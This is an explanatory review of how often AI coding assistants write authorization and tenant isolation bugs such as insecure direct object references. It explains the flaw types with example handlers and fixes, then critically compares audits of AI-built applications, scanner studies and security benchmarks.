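# Do AI coding assistants reproduce authorization and tenant isolation bugs?

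## Authorization, tenants and what counts as a bug

AI coding assistants are systems that write or change program code. Some complete a line as a programmer types, while others are agents that build a whole web application from a request in plain language. Many applications made with them hold records that belong to someone, such as invoices, patient notes, messages and customer lists. Such an application must check on every request whether the person asking may see or change the record. Business software often serves many customer organizations, called tenants, from one application and one database. It must then maintain tenant isolation, which means that nobody can read or change another tenant's data unless that tenant has shared it with them.

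Broken access control is the general name for these failures. Human programmers have produced them since web applications first had accounts, so it would be surprising if AI assistants never did. A team deciding whether to ship AI-written code needs to know how often assistants produce these failures, whether better instructions or safer defaults change the rate, and whether AI tools can find and fix the ones that remain.

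Authorization bugs can do a lot of damage. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) cites the €251 million fine that the Irish Data Protection Commission imposed on Meta in December 2024 over an access-control design defect that had exposed the profiles of 29 million users. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenReview, the platform on which many machine-learning conferences run peer review. In November 2025 the flaw revealed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions to one conference. People who obtained the data harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. The organizers restored the earlier scores and gave every submission a new area chair, but they could not make the reviews anonymous again.

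### A login check is not a permission check

Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorization determines whether that requester may perform a particular action on a particular record. People easily confuse the two because a page that requires a password looks protected even if it doesn't check what each user is allowed to do.

Suppose a customer has logged in to an invoicing service and opens invoice 41. The browser requests the address `/invoices/41`, and a handler, the piece of code that answers requests to that address, does the work. This one follows an example from Duarte and colleagues:

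```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:number>")
@login_required
def show_invoice(number):
    return db.execute(
        "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ?",
        [number])
```

The line `@login_required` handles authentication correctly by rejecting anyone who has not logged in. The handler then fetches the invoice whose number is in the URL and returns it without checking that it belongs to the caller. A customer who changes 41 to 42 in the address bar gets invoice 42, whoever it belongs to, and a short script could collect every invoice.

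The repair is one more condition in the query:

```python
    return db.execute(
        "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ? AND account_id = ?",
        [number, current_user.account_id])
```

If invoice 41 belongs to another account, the query now finds no row, and the application can answer as if the invoice did not exist. The added condition is an owner filter, which limits results to records that the caller or the caller's tenant may access.

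Ordinary testing can easily miss the faulty version. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of software flaws maintained by the US nonprofit MITRE, also uses an invoice query as the example in its *CWE-639* entry. In that example, the site shows each user a list of their own invoices, so every link an honest user clicks leads to a permitted record. An attacker can skip the list and send an invoice number directly. One of the entry's mitigations is to encrypt identifiers so that they are harder to guess. But encryption doesn't check permission, so someone who finds the identifier in a forwarded email still gets the invoice.

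### The intended policy and the implemented one

Whether the first handler is faulty depends on what the service is for. Liu and colleagues give this dependence a precise form. Let Q be the set of all requests that an application W could receive, each from a particular caller. The intended policy is a function

P : Q → {allow, deny}

that assigns to each request the answer the application is meant to give, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Its content comes from the designers or from the legal and business rules they work under. The implemented policy

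P_impl : Q → {allow, deny}

assigns to each request the answer the code actually gives. The two functions can disagree in either direction:

Vuln(W) = { q ∈ Q : P(q) = deny and P_impl(q) = allow }

Over(W) = { q ∈ Q : P(q) = allow and P_impl(q) = deny }

Vuln(W) contains the cases of under-restriction, which are requests the code allows but the policy forbids. An application has a broken access control vulnerability exactly when Vuln(W) contains at least one request. Over(W) contains the cases of over-restriction, where the code denies requests the policy allows. Liu and colleagues treat these as functionality or availability defects. Anyone grading code has to check both sets, because an application that refuses every request has an empty Vuln(W) but is useless.

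Whether the invoice query has a bug depends on P. The three versions of its condition below are judged under three policies a real business might have.

| The query selects by | Only the owning user may read an invoice | Everyone in the owning tenant may read it | Every logged-in user may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| invoice number alone | under-restriction | under-restriction | correct |
| number and tenant | under-restriction | correct | over-restriction |
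| number and owning user | correct | over-restriction | over-restriction |

The strictest query is wrong in two of the three businesses. In a company whose accountants share a ledger, it would block each accountant from seeing invoices entered by colleagues. A reader cannot tell from the handler alone which column applies.

A tester can observe P_impl by sending requests and checking the responses, but usually can't observe P. Liu and colleagues note that applications rarely document their intended policy, and that the source code is often its only real specification. This is a problem when that same code is being checked for bugs. A study that counts authorization bugs in AI-written code therefore has to define P first, either by writing it down or by inferring it from the request, the data model and the surrounding code. Two researchers who interpret the same application differently can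 get different counts without either making a mistake.

The allow-or-deny form is a poor fit for list requests, which are common. Any customer may ask for a list of invoices, so the code is right to answer, but the list may wrongly include other customers' rows. To fit this bug into the definitions, one has to treat each returned row as a separate request. Duarte and colleagues instead write the policy as a relation, permitted(u, r), which is true when principal u (the user, service or role on whose behalf a request arrives) may act on resource r. Lists then need no special handling, because every row r in the response must satisfy permitted(u, r).

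### The forms the flaw takes

The invoice bug is a failure at the level of a single object. It is usually called insecure direct object reference (IDOR) or broken object-level authorization (BOLA), and it is catalogued as CWE-639. Liu and colleagues place it in a three-level scheme from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes application security guidance. The object level sits between the coarser function level and the finer property level.

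Broken function-level authorization lets callers use an operation reserved for a role they don't have. If the invoicing service's refund handler checks only that the caller is logged in, any customer can refund their own purchases. This is CWE-862, Missing Authorization, because the handler never checks whether the caller is allowed to issue refunds. If it did check, but accepted any staff account when the policy requires a finance manager, the bug would be CWE-863, Incorrect Authorization.

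At the property level, the caller is allowed to access the object but not all of its fields. For example, a customer can edit their own profile, and the handler saves whatever fields the browser submits. If the customer adds a field called `role` with the value `admin`, the application makes them an administrator. That field should have been read-only. Other fields should stay hidden, such as an internal credit rating that the server sends with the rest of the record even though the profile page never displays it.

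This scheme has no separate level for tenant isolation failures, which are mostly object-level failures in which the owner is an organization. Suppose an accountant at one firm requests an invoice that belongs to another firm using the same service. The handler checks that the caller has the accountant role, but not that the caller belongs to the firm that owns the invoice, so the request passes. A reviewer glancing at the code would see a permission check. These failures can also expose more data than those involving a single user's records, since a list query without its tenant condition can give one customer a competitor's complete records.

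Security writers also classify these flaws by direction. A violation is horizontal when a user reaches the resources of a peer with the same privileges, as in the invoice and accountant examples, and vertical when a user gains powers above their own, as with the refund and the `admin` field. Liu and colleagues also distinguish flaws that disclose data from those that let the attacker create, alter or delete it. These categories can be combined. For example, changing another customer's invoice by supplying its number is a horizontal, write-based, object-level failure.

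The CWE categories for access control overlap, so statistics broken down by CWE number depend partly on the habits of whoever assigned the labels. CWE-284, Improper Access Control, is one of the catalogue's most abstract entries and covers the whole family. MITRE files CWE-639 under CWE-863, incorrect authorization, but the faulty invoice handler makes no ownership check at all, so an analyst could defensibly report it as CWE-862, missing authorization. The popular names overlap too. In its maintenance note on CWE-639, MITRE writes that the relationship between IDOR and BOLA still needs investigation and that it suspects IDOR is a part of BOLA.

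### Why injection is easier to define

SQL injection is a useful comparison because it can occur in the same file, behind the same login check. Duarte and colleagues pair the invoice handler with a search route that pastes the user's text straight into a database command. A caller who types fragments of SQL can change the command itself. The fix is to parameterize the query, which means sending the text separately so that the database treats it only as a value.

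In this defect, untrusted input flows from where it enters the program (the source) to a dangerous operation (the sink) without anything making it safe on the way. The property it violates is the same in every application, so the maker of a security tool can list, once for each language and its libraries, which functions read input and which operations must never receive it raw. The same list also works for programs written later.

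The faulty invoice handler passes that test because its query already uses a placeholder for the invoice number. The query in MITRE's example does too, so it is safe from injection, but it still returns anyone's invoice. MITRE's *CWE-566*, which covers the special case where the caller controls a database table's primary key, therefore recommends both a parameterized query and a check that the accepted values conform to the business rules.

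Static analysers, tools that check source code against fixed rules without running it, catch so few authorization bugs mainly because a general tool lacks each application's business rules. Duarte and colleagues point out that the same invoice handler would be correct in an application where invoices are shared documents. A rule that flagged every fetch by identifier would also wrongly flag product pages and public profiles.

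A second difficulty is that deciding whether a check is missing requires looking at the whole application. The query in the handler is wrong only if nothing else confines the caller to their own invoices. A shared base class might do that, or code that runs before every handler, or the database itself through row-level security, which applies an access condition to each row of a table whatever the query. Applications also differ in how they grant access and where they keep the logic. Liu and colleagues list session variables, permission tables and custom validators among the places to look, often spread over many files. Even when a guard exists, it may test the wrong role or the wrong object, like the one that let the accountant through.

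A person or an assistant writing the handler can avoid injection by knowing the language and framework well, but to avoid the invoice bug, either one must also know, or correctly guess, who is supposed to see invoices.

### Where the official rankings put it

Broken access control ranks first in OWASP's current edition of *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), as it did in the previous edition (2021). Injection ranks fifth and authentication failures seventh. OWASP notes that wider use of standardized frameworks appears to be reducing authentication failures. Frameworks help less with authorization because, although they can supply a ready-made login system, they can't supply an application's policy for who may access what.

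OWASP built the ranking on data from more than 2.8 million applications, and reports that on average 3.73% of those tested had one or more of the 40 weaknesses it groups under broken access control. This figure is a poor baseline for judging AI-written code because the true share is probably higher. OWASP says its data largely reflect what the industry can test for automatically, and an automatic test that has no information about the intended policy will not flag the invoice handler.

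MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks individual weaknesses by prevalence and severity. The table shows where the relevant ones rank, with two others for comparison. The last column counts the vulnerabilities of each type that also appear in a US government catalogue of flaws known to have been used in attacks.

| Weakness | 2025 rank | 2024 rank | Known exploited |
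|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-862, Missing Authorization | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| CWE-863, Incorrect Authorization | 17 | 18 | 4 |
| CWE-284, Improper Access Control | 19 | not ranked | 1 |
| CWE-639, Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key | 24 | 30 | 0 |
| CWE-89, SQL Injection | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| CWE-306, Missing Authentication for Critical Function | 21 | 25 | 11 |

The 2025 edition was still the latest list when MITRE last updated its *News & Events* (2026) on 28 October 2026. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced that edition on 11 December 2025, in *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), so the next edition may come out soon.

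All four authorization entries rose in the ranking or entered it, but part of that movement comes from changes in how vulnerabilities are recorded and labelled. MITRE (2025) based the ranking on 39,080 CVE records, the public notices that identify vulnerabilities in particular products, from the year to 1 June 2025. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), the team stopped converting labels to a simplified set of 130 weaknesses, and CWE-284 is one of the entries that the old method had left unranked. The share of records whose publisher supplied a CWE label also rose, from 53% to 67%. Liu and colleagues cite a 56% increase in CWE-862 between 2024 and 2025. Some of that increase probably reflects more records and fuller labelling, but the ranking cannot show how much.

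The zeros in the last column are harder to interpret. MITRE rates the likelihood of exploitation for CWE-639 as high, yet neither it nor CWE-862 has an entry among the known exploited flaws in this dataset, while missing authentication has eleven. One plausible reason is that an attacker usually needs an account to exploit an authorization flaw. Another is that CVE records mostly describe software that many organizations install. An application that an AI agent builds for a single company would seldom get a CVE record, even if it exposed many customers' invoices.

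## How often the bugs appear in applications built by AI

There are so few public records that measuring a rate for AI-built applications requires inspecting the applications themselves. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) audited 200 vibe-coded applications, which an AI agent writes almost entirely from plain-language requests. All 200 were live on the internet, and 64% had broken access control, the most common type of flaw found. The paper first appeared in June 2026 and has since been revised.

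### An audit of 200 live applications

Repositories aren't labeled as vibe-coded, so Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for traces of two popular tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a directory named `.claude/`, and Lovable, a platform that builds web applications through a chat, leaves its name in the page metadata. The search returned 74,800 repositories. After removing tutorials, trivial projects and oversized ones, the researchers had 38,078.

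The researchers then kept only repositories where an AI had made the first commit (a saved set of changes) and at least 90% of all commits, and had written at least 90% of the lines of code. They could identify AI commits because coding agents often sign their changes. Below the 90% threshold, they still found substantial logic written by people. This left 9,041 applications, of which 8,695 were web applications. The median repository had 8,254 lines of code and just over eight days between its first and last commit. Of the web applications, 984 had a working public address, and the researchers drew their sample of 200 at random from those.

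Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GitHub Copilot running GPT-5.3-Codex each audited all 200 applications twice, once with each of two sets of security instructions. The 800 audits produced 11,150 raw reports, many of which described the same flaw in different words. Deng and colleagues merged the duplicates and dropped flaws that an AI commit had not introduced, which left 2,125 candidates.

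A validation agent then traced each candidate through the source code, looked for guards along the way and tried a harmless probe on the live site. It rejected 838 candidates, leaving 1,287. Two authors then independently read the code and examined the site, keeping a flaw only if both judged it exploitable. They confirmed 1,186 flaws, about one for every nine raw reports.

Of the 200 applications, 182 had at least one confirmed flaw. Broken access control accounted for 339 flaws (28.6% of the total) across 128 applications. Injection came second, with 199 flaws in 108 applications. The table shows where the access-control flaws were and how severe the two authors judged them.

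| Location | Critical | High | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backend | 61 | 154 | 39 | 7 | 261 |
| Frontend | 9 | 43 | 21 | 4 | 77 |
| Configuration | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 71 | 197 | 60 | 11 | 339 |

The first two columns add up to 268 critical or high flaws out of 339 (79%), compared with 60% for all the other categories combined. One of the live applications, a platform for healthcare providers, exposed a large volume of customer information because of broken access control.

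About three quarters of the access-control flaws were in backend code, which runs on the server, while injection flaws were split almost evenly between the backend and frontend. An owner filter has to be in the backend because users control their own browsers and can bypass any check that runs only in the frontend.

The 64% includes more than the invoice bug, because Deng and colleagues sorted flaws into OWASP's ten broad categories. An administrator page open to everyone counts, as does an invoice query without an owner filter. The paper doesn't break the 339 down further, and it classifies applications by type and technology, not by whether several customers share them. It therefore gives no rate for IDOR alone or for tenant isolation failures.

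The figure is also a rate per application, and larger applications have more places where a flaw can occur. Deng and colleagues found an average of 2.1 flaws of all categories in applications of up to 5,000 lines and 12.4 in those above 20,000. The 128 applications with access-control flaws averaged between two and three such flaws each. The number of correct checks in those applications is unknown, so the audit cannot be used to estimate how likely an agent is to get any one handler right.

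### How far to trust the count

A count like this can be too high because some confirmed flaws are not real, or too low because the auditors missed some.

In the human review, the two authors rejected as false alarms 101 of the 1,287 candidates that the validation agent had passed. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement), but they worked from the audit reports, so both could have accepted the same plausible but mistaken argument. They also had to infer each application's intended policy. Mistakes are unlikely when a stranger can download patient records, because no sensible policy allows that, but more likely when the question is whether two colleagues may read each other's invoices. The high share of severe flaws suggests that most cases are obvious, although a flaw can be rated severe even when the intended policy is uncertain.

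The study looked only for under-restriction. An application that wrongly locked its own customers out would have passed the audit.

To estimate how much the audits missed, Deng and colleagues asked two security researchers who had not helped design the method to examine 20 of the repositories without seeing the reports. Everything those two found was already on the list. The paper concludes that the miss rate is below 15%, using a shortcut called the rule of three. The reasoning behind it runs as follows. Let p be the share of repositories in which such an outside review would find something new. The chance that 20 reviews in a row find nothing new is

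(1 − p)²⁰

and this falls to 5% when p is about 0.14. The shortcut, 3 divided by the number of trials, gives 3/20 = 0.15. So the bound applies to the share of repositories with a detectable omission, which is different from the share of flaws missed. It also assumes that the outside reviewers would notice what the agents did not. If a subtle flaw escapes both, the test shows nothing.

In a second check, the method found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure web shop that OWASP maintains for security training. This is an easier test than a real application, because the flaws were put there to be found and many people have published solutions. Some of them became public only after the models' training data ended, so recall explains less of the result than it otherwise might.

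If the two authors judged the confirmed cases correctly, 64% is a minimum for these 200 applications, because any missed flaws could only raise the figure.

Claude Code also audited code that it had written, which could distort the count in either direction. A model that left out an owner check because nothing in the request called for one might miss the same gap when auditing the code. It might also detect flaws more easily in its own code than in other code. However, half of the audits used a model from a different company, and a flaw became a candidate if any of the four audits reported it, so a blind spot specific to Claude would have caused few flaws to be missed. Deng and colleagues also analysed the Claude Code and Lovable repositories separately. The two groups had similarly high rates of flaws and similar rankings of flaw categories, with a correlation of 0.73.

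The sample is a bigger limitation than the auditors. It contains only public GitHub repositories whose owners had left the tools' traces in place, and the 90% rule selects projects in which people wrote almost nothing. It therefore excludes companies whose engineers review and rewrite an agent's changes in private repositories. Even for the 984 live applications that Deng and colleagues sampled from, the result has a margin of error of six or seven percentage points.

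Coding models have also improved since agents wrote much of this code, but they can still reproduce the bugs. When Deng and colleagues gave 70 of the original tasks to an agent running GPT-5.6-Terra, it reintroduced the original flaw in about a quarter of runs.

There is good evidence that most live web applications that Claude Code or Lovable wrote with hardly any human code have at least one exploitable access-control flaw. The audit gives no rate for AI-assisted code in general.

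### The same question with a conventional scanner

*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) used a different detector, the static analyser Semgrep, and found a very different list of flaws. The researchers started with 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes that a project's maintainers review before merging) that five coding agents had submitted to GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. They selected 675 that dealt with security and ran Semgrep on each project before and after the change.

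Of the 675 changes, 104 (15.4%) introduced at least one new alert, for a total of 853 alerts. The largest group, 306, concerned regular expressions (patterns for matching text) that an attacker can force to run extremely slowly. Another 110 concerned command injection, and 87 concerned path traversal, in which a crafted file name reaches files outside the intended folder. None of the ten most common types was an authorization weakness. The paper's breakdown by agent and outcome lists only eight alerts for CWE-639, the invoice bug, all from Copilot pull requests that maintainers had not yet decided on.

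In most cases Semgrep could not have detected a missing owner check, because Rabbi and colleagues used only its default rules, a limitation they acknowledge. The eight alerts show that some default rules recognize particular forms of the flaw, but recognizing it in general would take project-specific rules, as Semgrep's maker has conceded. In *Catching IDORs, Broken Authorization, and Other Logic Issues with Semgrep AI-Powered Detection*, a post on the company's blog, Moxon (2025) writes that complex custom rules could find such flaws in theory, but that few teams have the time or expertise to write them, so the flaws go undetected in practice. The post advertises an AI product meant to fill this gap, which gives the company a reason to stress it, though a vendor has little to gain from overstating the weakness of its own standard rules.

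Rabbi and colleagues also selected pull requests in a way that made authorization bugs harder to find. Their first filter searched for 66 security terms, including "injection", "path traversal", "privilege escalation" and "unauthorized", but not "authorization", "permission", "access control" or "tenant". More importantly, a missing owner check usually occurs in a pull request for an ordinary feature. If an agent adds a page for exporting invoices and omits the owner check, the description will probably mention invoices and exports but no security terms, so the pull request won't enter the sample.

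Even the regular-expression result depends on a small number of pull requests. Of the 306 alerts, 289 came from the only 15 rejected Copilot pull requests that had any.

The two studies are compatible because they looked for bugs in different ways. Deng and colleagues used agents that read the whole application and probed the running site, and access-control flaws were the most common kind they found. Rabbi and colleagues matched patterns in code changes that were mostly unrelated to access control, and such flaws barely appeared. A team that runs Semgrep's default rules on AI-written code and sees no access-control alerts has learned very little about that code's authorization.

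### Whether people write fewer of these bugs

AI assistants "reproduce" authorization bugs in the sense that they write the same kinds of bug as people. They may have learned to do so from human code, since they train on public repositories that contain many handlers with these bugs, but none of the studies here traces an authorization flaw back to training data. Determining whether assistants leave out authorization checks more often than people do requires a comparison with human-written code.

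Deng and colleagues print OWASP figures beside their own "for reference only", and the two sets do not give a reliable comparison between AI-built and human-written applications. For broken access control, OWASP's figure is 3.74% and theirs is 64%, about seventeen times higher. But Deng and colleagues used four AI audits, live probing and human review, which can find many authorization flaws that OWASP's largely automated tests would miss. It is also not established that people wrote the applications in OWASP's data.

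ZeroPath's *The Security Bug That's in 73% of Codebases (Including Yours)* (2025) reports authorization flaws in 73% of 1,000 web application codebases, which were not selected as AI-written. Against this baseline, AI-built applications would have a slightly lower rate of flaws, reversing the result. But the figure deserves little weight. ZeroPath sells a tool that finds these flaws, and its post doesn't explain how it chose the codebases or confirmed the findings. The post also says OWASP found broken access control in 94% of applications, but in OWASP's 2021 ranking, 94% was the share of applications tested for it.

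Several research groups have compared AI and human code directly, but most of their detectors don't look for missing authorization. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared agents' pull requests with human ones from GitHub projects over the same months. Among the 8,933 pull requests with analysable code, 2.9% of the agents' and 4.6% of the human ones contained at least one suspicious security pattern. The search covered eight types of weakness, including hardcoded passwords, SQL injection and weak cryptography, but not missing or incorrect authorization checks.

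*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) matched AI and human code more carefully. It identified AI-written functions and files from code comments that mentioned AI, then paired each with code of similar length from the same repository, written before the project's first known use of AI. CodeQL, another static analyser, raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were practically equal, at 0.514 and 0.52. In both groups, the two most common alert types concerned unused or ineffective code. The results include no separate figure for access control.

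By contrast, an earlier comparison, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), found more vulnerable samples among AI code than human code in both Python and Java. The gap came largely from flaws other than authorization and tenant isolation bugs. In Java, one model's code had 30,031 cases of sensitive information exposed through log files, compared with 3,736 in the human code. Leftover debugging code and hardcoded credentials were also more common. The studies may disagree partly because developers revise an assistant's suggestions before the code settles in a repository, as the matched comparison suggests.

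*AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,000 code changes linked to public vulnerability records and used a classifier to estimate whether AI or a person had written each piece of code. Among the weakness types most associated with AI code, access control and permissions made up 9.6%, while input validation and encoding made up 62.7%. Wang and colleagues infer that AI's flaws come from unsafe coding patterns rather than permission bypasses.

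That inference is weak because applications like those Deng and colleagues audited rarely appear in public records. Wang and colleagues also developed their classifier using human code from 2008 to 2010 and AI code from recent models, so it may partly detect the age of the coding style. The 9.6% describes the make-up of a ranked list, not how often either group gets authorization wrong.

The most repeated comparison is that AI code has 2.74 times as many security flaws as human code. It comes from *Our new report* (2025) by CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review. CodeRabbit analysed 470 open-source pull requests, treating 320 as AI-assisted because they showed signs of it and assuming that people alone had written the other 150. It claimed that security issues were "up to" 2.74 times as frequent in the AI-assisted pull requests.

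The maximum ratio, 2.74, is for a single type of flaw, cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser (Patel, 2025, *The 2.74× Problem*, a post for the security vendor Pixee). The post's headline nonetheless says that AI code ships with "nearly 3×" more security flaws. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* reports a ratio of about 1.5 for security issues overall.

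Patel also gives a ratio of 1.91 for insecure direct object references, the invoice bug. Of all these comparisons, CodeRabbit's is the only one that offers a human-to-AI ratio for a specific authorization flaw, and it is a vendor's figure with several problems:

- CodeRabbit counted what automated review reported, and a reported flaw is not necessarily a real one.
- It counted issues per pull request and not per line. In Kraishan's data, the median human pull request changed 52 lines and the median Claude Code one changed 495, although the other four agents were much closer to the human figure. Longer changes give a reviewer more to flag, which could inflate the ratio.
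- CodeRabbit could not confirm who wrote what. Any hidden AI code in the human group would make the two groups look more alike than they are and so shrink the ratio.
- With only 150 pull requests in the human group, a few object-reference findings more or fewer could move the ratio considerably.

No sound human baseline exists for authorization flaws. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), which compares human and AI code in three languages, reports that benchmark studies of security in general typically analyse generated code without matched human code, and that direct comparisons remain narrow. To establish a baseline for authorization, researchers would have to put human-written applications of similar size and purpose through the same audits and human review as the AI-built ones, without telling the reviewers which were which. They would also have to separate the effect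 of who wrote the code from the effect of the framework, because recent applications written entirely by people are becoming hard to find and older ones use older frameworks with different defaults.

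## What happens when assistants are set the same application to build

The audit of 200 live applications could not show what each owner had asked for, and the applications differed in size and purpose. In a controlled build, researchers give several assistants the same specification and compare the results. They know which model wrote each version, and they can repeat runs to check whether an error recurs or was a chance result. The specification also states part of the intended access policy, so they have to guess less about it than an outsider examining a finished site.

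The applications in these studies tend to be small because someone has to check every version. The results also depend heavily on which application the researchers choose, since an assistant can make many permission mistakes when writing a forum with moderators but none when writing a calculator.

### Attacking 392 generated backends

The largest of these tests is BaxBench, which Vero, Mündler and colleagues introduced in *BAXBENCH* (2025). Its 392 tasks pair each of 28 backend scenarios, such as a shopping cart or a mailing-list manager, with each of 14 web frameworks in six programming languages. The model receives an OpenAPI specification, a machine-readable list of the addresses the application must answer and the inputs and outputs of each, and writes the whole backend.

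The evaluation starts the backend in an isolated container and runs two sets of checks. Functional tests establish whether it does what the specification requires. Exploits prepared by security experts then attack it through its own addresses, or search its database for sensitive data stored unsafely. This gives two scores:

pass@1 = share of generated backends that pass every functional test

sec_pass@1 = share that pass every functional test and resist every exploit

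The second score partly avoids rewarding backends that are too restrictive, because a backend that refuses the legitimate requests in the functional tests fails at the first stage. The score is an upper bound on security, since an attack that the tests don't include might still succeed.

OpenAI's o3-mini had the best security score, with 61% of its backends working and 37% both working and secure. OpenAI's o1 had slightly more working backends (62%), but at least one exploit succeeded against half of those. Vero and colleagues also ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet inside an agent program on 351 of the tasks. Its share of working backends rose from 53.6% to 59.5%, but the share that were both working and secure fell from 32.9% to 31.8%. All eleven models in the paper date from early 2025 or earlier, so these scores no longer describe current assistants.

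Access control makes up a small part of the benchmark. The paper lists the weaknesses that each scenario's exploits target, for a total of 93 pairs of scenario and weakness. Eleven of those pairs, spread over 10 of the 28 scenarios, involve CWE-284 (improper access control) or CWE-863 (incorrect authorization). Some of the ten scenarios have little to do with ownership, such as a service with a single address that extracts frames from videos. The scenarios most similar to the invoice service are a store for users' secrets, a store for credit card numbers and a shopping cart. None of the 28 descriptions mentions tenants.

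The headline score combines all these weaknesses, so a model that failed all ten access-control scenarios and passed the rest would score 64%, far above the best result in the paper. The applications are also tiny, with about two addresses each and at most five, which leaves little room for complicated permissions.

BaxBench starts every application from scratch, whereas most programmers add to existing code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Vechev, 2026) reports an experiment with 96 tasks in which agents had to add a new backend to a repository that already held others. When the neighbouring applications were insecure, the share of correct and secure results fell by 3.4% on average. This drop is small and covers security flaws in general, so the effect on authorization alone could be larger or smaller.

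### What other coding benchmarks cover

BaxBench's exploits can send any series of requests to a running application, so they could log in as one user and request another user's record, which many other benchmarks cannot do. Vero and colleagues describe CWEval, an earlier benchmark, as testing single functions and one weakness per task. Such a test can show whether a function handles hostile text safely, but not whether one user can retrieve another's invoice, because that requires a running application.

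*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* describes SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks that use whole projects from real software. Each task is set in a place where human developers once made a security mistake. SWE-Agent with Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the most working code, solving 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were secure. In slides by Zhao (2025), the average secure share across all 12 agents is below 10%.

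The security company Endor Labs runs a leaderboard built on SusVibes. Vaughan (2026), in *The Security Decisions AI Agents Make*, says it uses 200 tasks from 108 Python projects, covering 77 types of weakness. Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 produced working code in 84.4% of tasks and secure code in 7.8%. For Codex running GPT-5.4, the figures were 62.6% and 17.3%. Working code was much more common than in the earlier Claude 4 Sonnet result, but secure code was not. The comparison is inexact because the two sets of tasks differ slightly.

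*Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) sums up the league's results by stating that over 80% of AI-generated code contains vulnerabilities, a broader claim than the tasks support. Every task comes from a place where a person had already introduced a flaw, so the failure rate on ordinary features should be lower. The score is even less informative about authorization, because it pools 77 weakness types. A task would require a second user only if the flaw the project's developers had fixed involved one.

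### Scanners and a manual audit on the same code

*Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends* (Khan, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Turku, examines 75 backends written by GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model wrote five backends for each of five tasks: login, role-based permissions, file upload, payments and webhooks (automatic notifications from one service to another). All the backends used Python, the FastAPI framework and a PostgreSQL database, and the prompts contained no security advice.

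The permissions task was to build a document management system with three roles, in which administrators may delete documents, editors may update them and viewers may only read them. The prompt didn't specify who assigns the roles, or whether an editor may update every document or only some, so the models had to supply those rules themselves.

Khan first ran two static analysers, Bandit and Semgrep, which raised at least one alert on 61 of the 75 backends. After Khan discarded false alarms, 107 findings remained. They fall into six weakness types, mostly to do with credentials, network configuration and error handling, and none of the six is an authorization weakness. The permissions backends accounted for 52 of the findings, but more than three quarters of those were credentials written directly into the code.

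The next test used Schemathesis, a tool that reads an application's specification and sends the running application many valid and invalid requests. Of its 161 findings, 70 were crashes and 10 were refusals that, under Khan's rules, may have over-restricted public addresses. None of the findings was a request that got past an access check.

That clean result is almost meaningless for authorization, because a tester needs two accounts to find the invoice bug and the scanner usually had none. Only 13 of the 88 scans ran with a logged-in user, all 13 on the login task. In the permissions backends, only an administrator could create accounts and no administrator existed at the start, so the scanner reached only the public addresses.

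For each task, Khan then took the three backends with the fewest scanner findings and the three with the most, read their code and attacked them by hand. Of these 30 backends, 22 had at least one confirmed flaw, including all six from the permissions task. GPT-5.2 wrote the three permissions backends with the fewest scanner findings. Not every flaw concerned authorization. In one of those three, a huge request could crash the application before it checked the caller's credentials.

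In two others, GPT-5.2 let callers choose their own role when creating an account. DeepSeek V3.2 made the same mistake in a way that is harder to spot, as in this simplified version:

```python
class Account(BaseModel):
    name: str
    role: Role

class NewAccount(Account):
    password: str
```

`NewAccount` lists the fields that a visitor may submit when signing up. It adds a password and inherits every field in `Account`, including `role`, so a visitor can sign up as an administrator. This is the property-level failure described earlier. The scanners did not flag it because the request matches the declared format.

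Khan also reports repeated object-level failures in DeepSeek's backends, the same type as the invoice bug, but doesn't count them separately. In the thesis's recommendations, Khan credits dynamic scanning with catching the object-level flaws, but in the conclusion, Khan credits the manual tests. The results support the conclusion. Khan's report that visitors could make themselves administrators also seems to conflict with the statement that only administrators could create accounts in the permissions backends, though both could be true of different versions.

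The 73% rate of flawed backends in the manual audit doesn't apply to all 75 backends, because Khan deliberately picked extreme cases. Comparisons between models are also unreliable. GPT-5.2 had eight findings in the permissions task against three each for the other two models, but three of the six audited backends were GPT-5.2's and only one was Gemini's. The study does show that two static analysers and a dynamic scanner reported no authorization bypass in code where a person found several.

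### Two comparisons by security companies

In December 2025 Tenzai, a startup that makes an AI hacking agent, had five coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Replit and Devin) build the same three applications. Tenzai's researcher Ori David published the results in January 2026. The totals per agent ranged only from 13 to 16 flaws, according to xhack-net. David told Holmes and McLaughlin, in *Anthropic and OpenAI's Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws*, that there was no real winner.

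SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports 69 flaws across the 15 applications. A later talk on the research at AppSec Day Israel (2026) gave the total as 70. According to the talk's abstract, the team combined three static analysers with two AI agents that attacked the running applications, and a person verified every finding. None of the 15 applications had an exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaw.

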